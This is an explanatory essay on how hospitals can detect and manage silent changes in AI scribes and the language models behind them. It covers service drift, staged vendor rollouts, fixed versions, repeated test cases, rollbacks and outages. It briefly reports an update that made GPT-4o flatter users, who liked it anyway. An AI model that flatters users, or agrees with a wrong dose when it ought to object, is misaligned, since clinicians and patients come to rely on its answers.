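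In health care, the most widespread use of language models is probably the AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of those notes, or 4.7%, for wrong inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and scored each error's potential harm from 0 to 5. A doctor had to read every note in the sample, whereas a sepsis study can score tens of thousands of patients automatically.

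The pilot also tracked how much of each draft the physicians changed, using figures from the vendor. Like a count of sepsis alerts, this measure is easy to collect and available immediately, but it can mislead. If physicians change less of the drafts this month, the drafts may be better, or the physicians may have stopped reading them closely.

*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that a shared scribe's errors may be more uniform from visit to visit and less conspicuous than doctors' own, and therefore harder to catch in a routine review. Doctors' notes already contain many errors, including old ones copied from one note to the next, but doctors' bad habits vary. A shared scribe that tends to omit, say, a patient's doubts about a treatment may do so for every doctor who uses it.

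Hospitals may not know that they depend on the same model. The scribes Abridge, DAX Copilot and DeepScribe work with the record systems of several large vendors, including Epic and Oracle Health (*Large Language Models in Surgery*). A scribe company may rent its language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Two hospitals with different record systems and scribes could therefore fail together because of one update by a company that neither has a contract with.

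A model's name may not reveal much either. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticizes a review of language models in mental health care for treating "GPT-4" as a single model when the name had covered several versions that behaved differently. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in behavior caused by a provider's unannounced updates. In the dataset shift of spring 2020, by contrast, the patients changed rather than the model.

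### Little clinical evidence on updates

Nobody appears to have measured an AI scribe's errors at several hospitals before and after a vendor's update. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* is the closest study. It used language models to decide which of five outcomes patients in a clinical trial had had, based on transcripts of follow-up calls. It ran GPT-4 on one center's interviews in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and the model's overall agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly between the three dates.

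The interviews were the same each time, so the differences presumably came from changes to GPT-4 or to how OpenAI ran it. GPT-4's overall agreement also varied with the prompt, from 87.6% with a plain prompt to 86.0% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. This analysis took place after the trial had finished and did not affect anyone's care.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* covers several hospitals but tested models outside live use. For simple tasks, such as finding basic errors in a report, the pattern of results was fairly stable across hospitals. Results on harder tasks, such as reasoning about the standard categories of cancer risk, depended more on local terminology and on how complete the reports were. Newer models scored higher on average, but they varied so much that a hospital can't assume the latest one is better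 for its purpose.

Studies of AI scribes in real clinics mostly measure time saved or doctors' opinions. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the studies were generally of low quality. In the single medical group described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors audited random samples of their own notes and found that inventions and omissions were infrequent. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that little research has compared real drafts with the final notes clinicians signed.

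The choice of scribe seems to matter somewhat. In a crossover trial with 18 emergency physicians, DAX scored 39 on a standard scale of note quality and Abridge scored 36.5, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The same review describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which Abridge's notes were about as good as human scribes' for adults but worse for children. A hospital that tested only adult visits would have missed the problem with children's notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that all of them left out information.

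Published error rates vary too widely to be much use as a baseline. *CARE* (2026) cites omission rates from 3–4% to 47%, and rates of invented content from 1–2% to 42%. Part of the gap is probably due to different ways of counting errors. The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one invented statement. If each statement has a 1.5% chance of being invented and a summary contains 30 statements, about 36% of summaries will have at least one. A vendor could therefore correctly quote 1.5% while a hospital correctly measures 36%. The sepsis model's AUROC similarly depended on which predictions researchers counted.

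### Releasing a change in stages

The vendor can limit the damage by giving a change to a small share of users first. If it updates 50 hospitals out of 500 and waits a week, a fault that appears in that week harms at most 50. But this works only if the vendor can recognize the fault. For example, OpenAI tried its April update on a small group of users, who liked it despite its fault.

Testing an update on a small share of traffic also makes a rare fault harder to detect. Suppose a vendor gets a million requests a day, and 2% of them normally lead to a complaint. It sends 1% of the traffic to a new version that spoils 0.8% of answers, and a quarter of the people who get spoiled answers complain. The vendor expects 200 complaints from the 10,000 requests in the trial and gets about 220, a difference that could easily be chance. Releasing the version to everyone would have produced about 22,000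 complaints instead of 20,000, far more than chance could explain, but it would also have spoiled 8,000 answers in a day. Running the small trial for longer is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic said after the 2026 incident that it would do this for changes that might reduce quality.

The people in the trial should also use what customers will use. Anthropic decided in 2026 that more of its staff should work with the public version of Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the company had already moved all internal use of its own programming tool to the customers' setup when it looked into complaints about the tool.

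### What a fixed version fixes

A hospital, or the company that supplies its scribe, can often request a specific dated version of a model instead of the latest one. This would have protected it from a change like the GPT-4o update, which altered the trained model. It would not have helped with the 2025 faults, when Anthropic's servers mishandled requests to models whose version had not changed. It would not have helped Claude Code users in 2026 either, because the product's settings and instructions changed while the model stayed the same. A hospital that wants a stable scribe also needs the scribe company to keep its own prompts and software unchanged.

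Staying on a fixed version also delays repairs. If a vendor corrects a tendency to confuse two drug names, a hospital on a fixed version keeps the error until it has tested the new version and switched. That can take years, as the slow retirement of version 1 of the sepsis model showed. Vendors of language models eventually retire old versions, so the hospital can only postpone the switch.

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests another option, running an open-source model on the hospital's own computers and controlling the system prompt. Nobody outside the hospital can then change the model, but the hospital has to find and repair faults in its own servers. Anthropic has specialists for this work and still took weeks to do it. Self-hosting is probably realistic only for large health systems.

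### A standing set of test cases

Before accepting a new version, a hospital can test it on cases where it already knows what a good answer contains. Suppose the hospital keeps recordings of 200 visits, with the patients' consent, and a list of the facts each note must include. The old version misses something important in 8 of the 200 notes, and the new one in 16.

The hospital used the same visits both times, so it can look at the notes that changed. Say 10 notes went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Had the hospital used two different sets of visits, the overall difference could fairly easily have been chance (P is about 0.09). Reusing the visits removes the noise from some visits being harder than others.

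A small hospital can test an updated language model more easily than it can test its sepsis model, because it doesn't have to wait for new cases. It can rerun 200 old visits in an afternoon, and someone then has to check only the notes that differ in substance. It should run each visit several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same request.

The method can't detect a change in the patients, because the cases stay the same. It works best when the hospital knows that something has changed, but some updates are unannounced, so the hospital also has to run the cases on a schedule. Even then, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random would have about a 20% chance of missing all 200 cases. The cases also test only for problems that the people who wrote them thought of. A set of ordinary visits would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery. Detecting it would have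 required a case where, for example, a doctor proposes the wrong dose and the model should object.

A hospital can find some faults sooner by combining its results across tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task has a few scattered errors that look unremarkable. The combined errors show that quality falls whenever the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the inputs restores quality in all three tasks. Combining results across hospitals could also work, if they record which model each product uses.

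*CARE* proposes an automatic check that flags passages in each draft that may need the doctor's attention, without changing the text. The check is designed to work with any summarizer after being adjusted on sample data. An unannounced update to the model could make that adjustment out of date, so the hospital would need to test the check along with the model.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) notes that there is limited guidance on monitoring AI summary systems for drift once they are in use. The paper describes summaries that clinical staff assess at Guy's and St Thomas' in London.

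### Undoing an update

A vendor can restore an earlier version quickly if it has kept one and knows which change to reverse. OpenAI knew which change to reverse and restored the earlier version in about a day. Anthropic took six weeks in 2025, most of which it spent finding out what was wrong. It removed one change from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault in that model.

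A rollback corrects only future answers. Notes written with the faulty version stay in patients' records, where other doctors or another AI tool may read them months later. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* warns that small inaccuracies can persist and accumulate when they inform later documentation. To find the affected notes, a hospital has to know when each was written and by which version. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends that laboratories document the version they validated and retest after any substantial update. Storing the scribe's version with every note would be sensible, but a hospital can do this only if the scribe company provides it.

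While a model is under suspicion, doctors can go back to writing their own notes. This is simple and fairly safe, but somebody has to decide to do it, and intermittent faults give them little reason to. It also gets harder with time, because a clinic that has used the hours saved to book more patients can't easily free up those hours for writing notes.

Shared incident reports can help hospitals decide. In both Claude incidents, users' reports led to the discovery, and Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples were especially useful. Hospitals will find such examples difficult to supply because theirs contain patient information. They can still report the time, the product, the model version and the cloud service it ran on. If the cloud service had been left out, reports from Bedrock customers in August 2025 would have seemed to contradict the rest. Some vendors are also legally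 required to report serious incidents, but those reports don't necessarily reach other hospitals.

### When the system stops working altogether

An outage differs from other failures because everyone can see it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Mass General Brigham canceled its non-urgent operations and appointments that day. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who were monitoring hospital networks from outside, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals.

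The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure on a larger scale than anything the sepsis model caused, but nobody needed outcome data or a statistician to detect it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer because many of the crashed machines could not download a repair, so staff had to fix them one at a time. With the Claude faults of 2025, most of the delay came before the repair, while people were working out whether anything was wrong.

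Preparing for outages can make wrong answers more likely. A hospital might set its AI scribe to switch automatically to another company's model whenever the usual one is down, but it may never have tested that backup with its own prompts and patients. Models from different companies also share many errors, so the backup is a weak check on the original. It would be sensible to run the standing test cases on both models whenever either changes. If the hospital hasn't done that, having doctors type their own notes for a few hours is probably safer.
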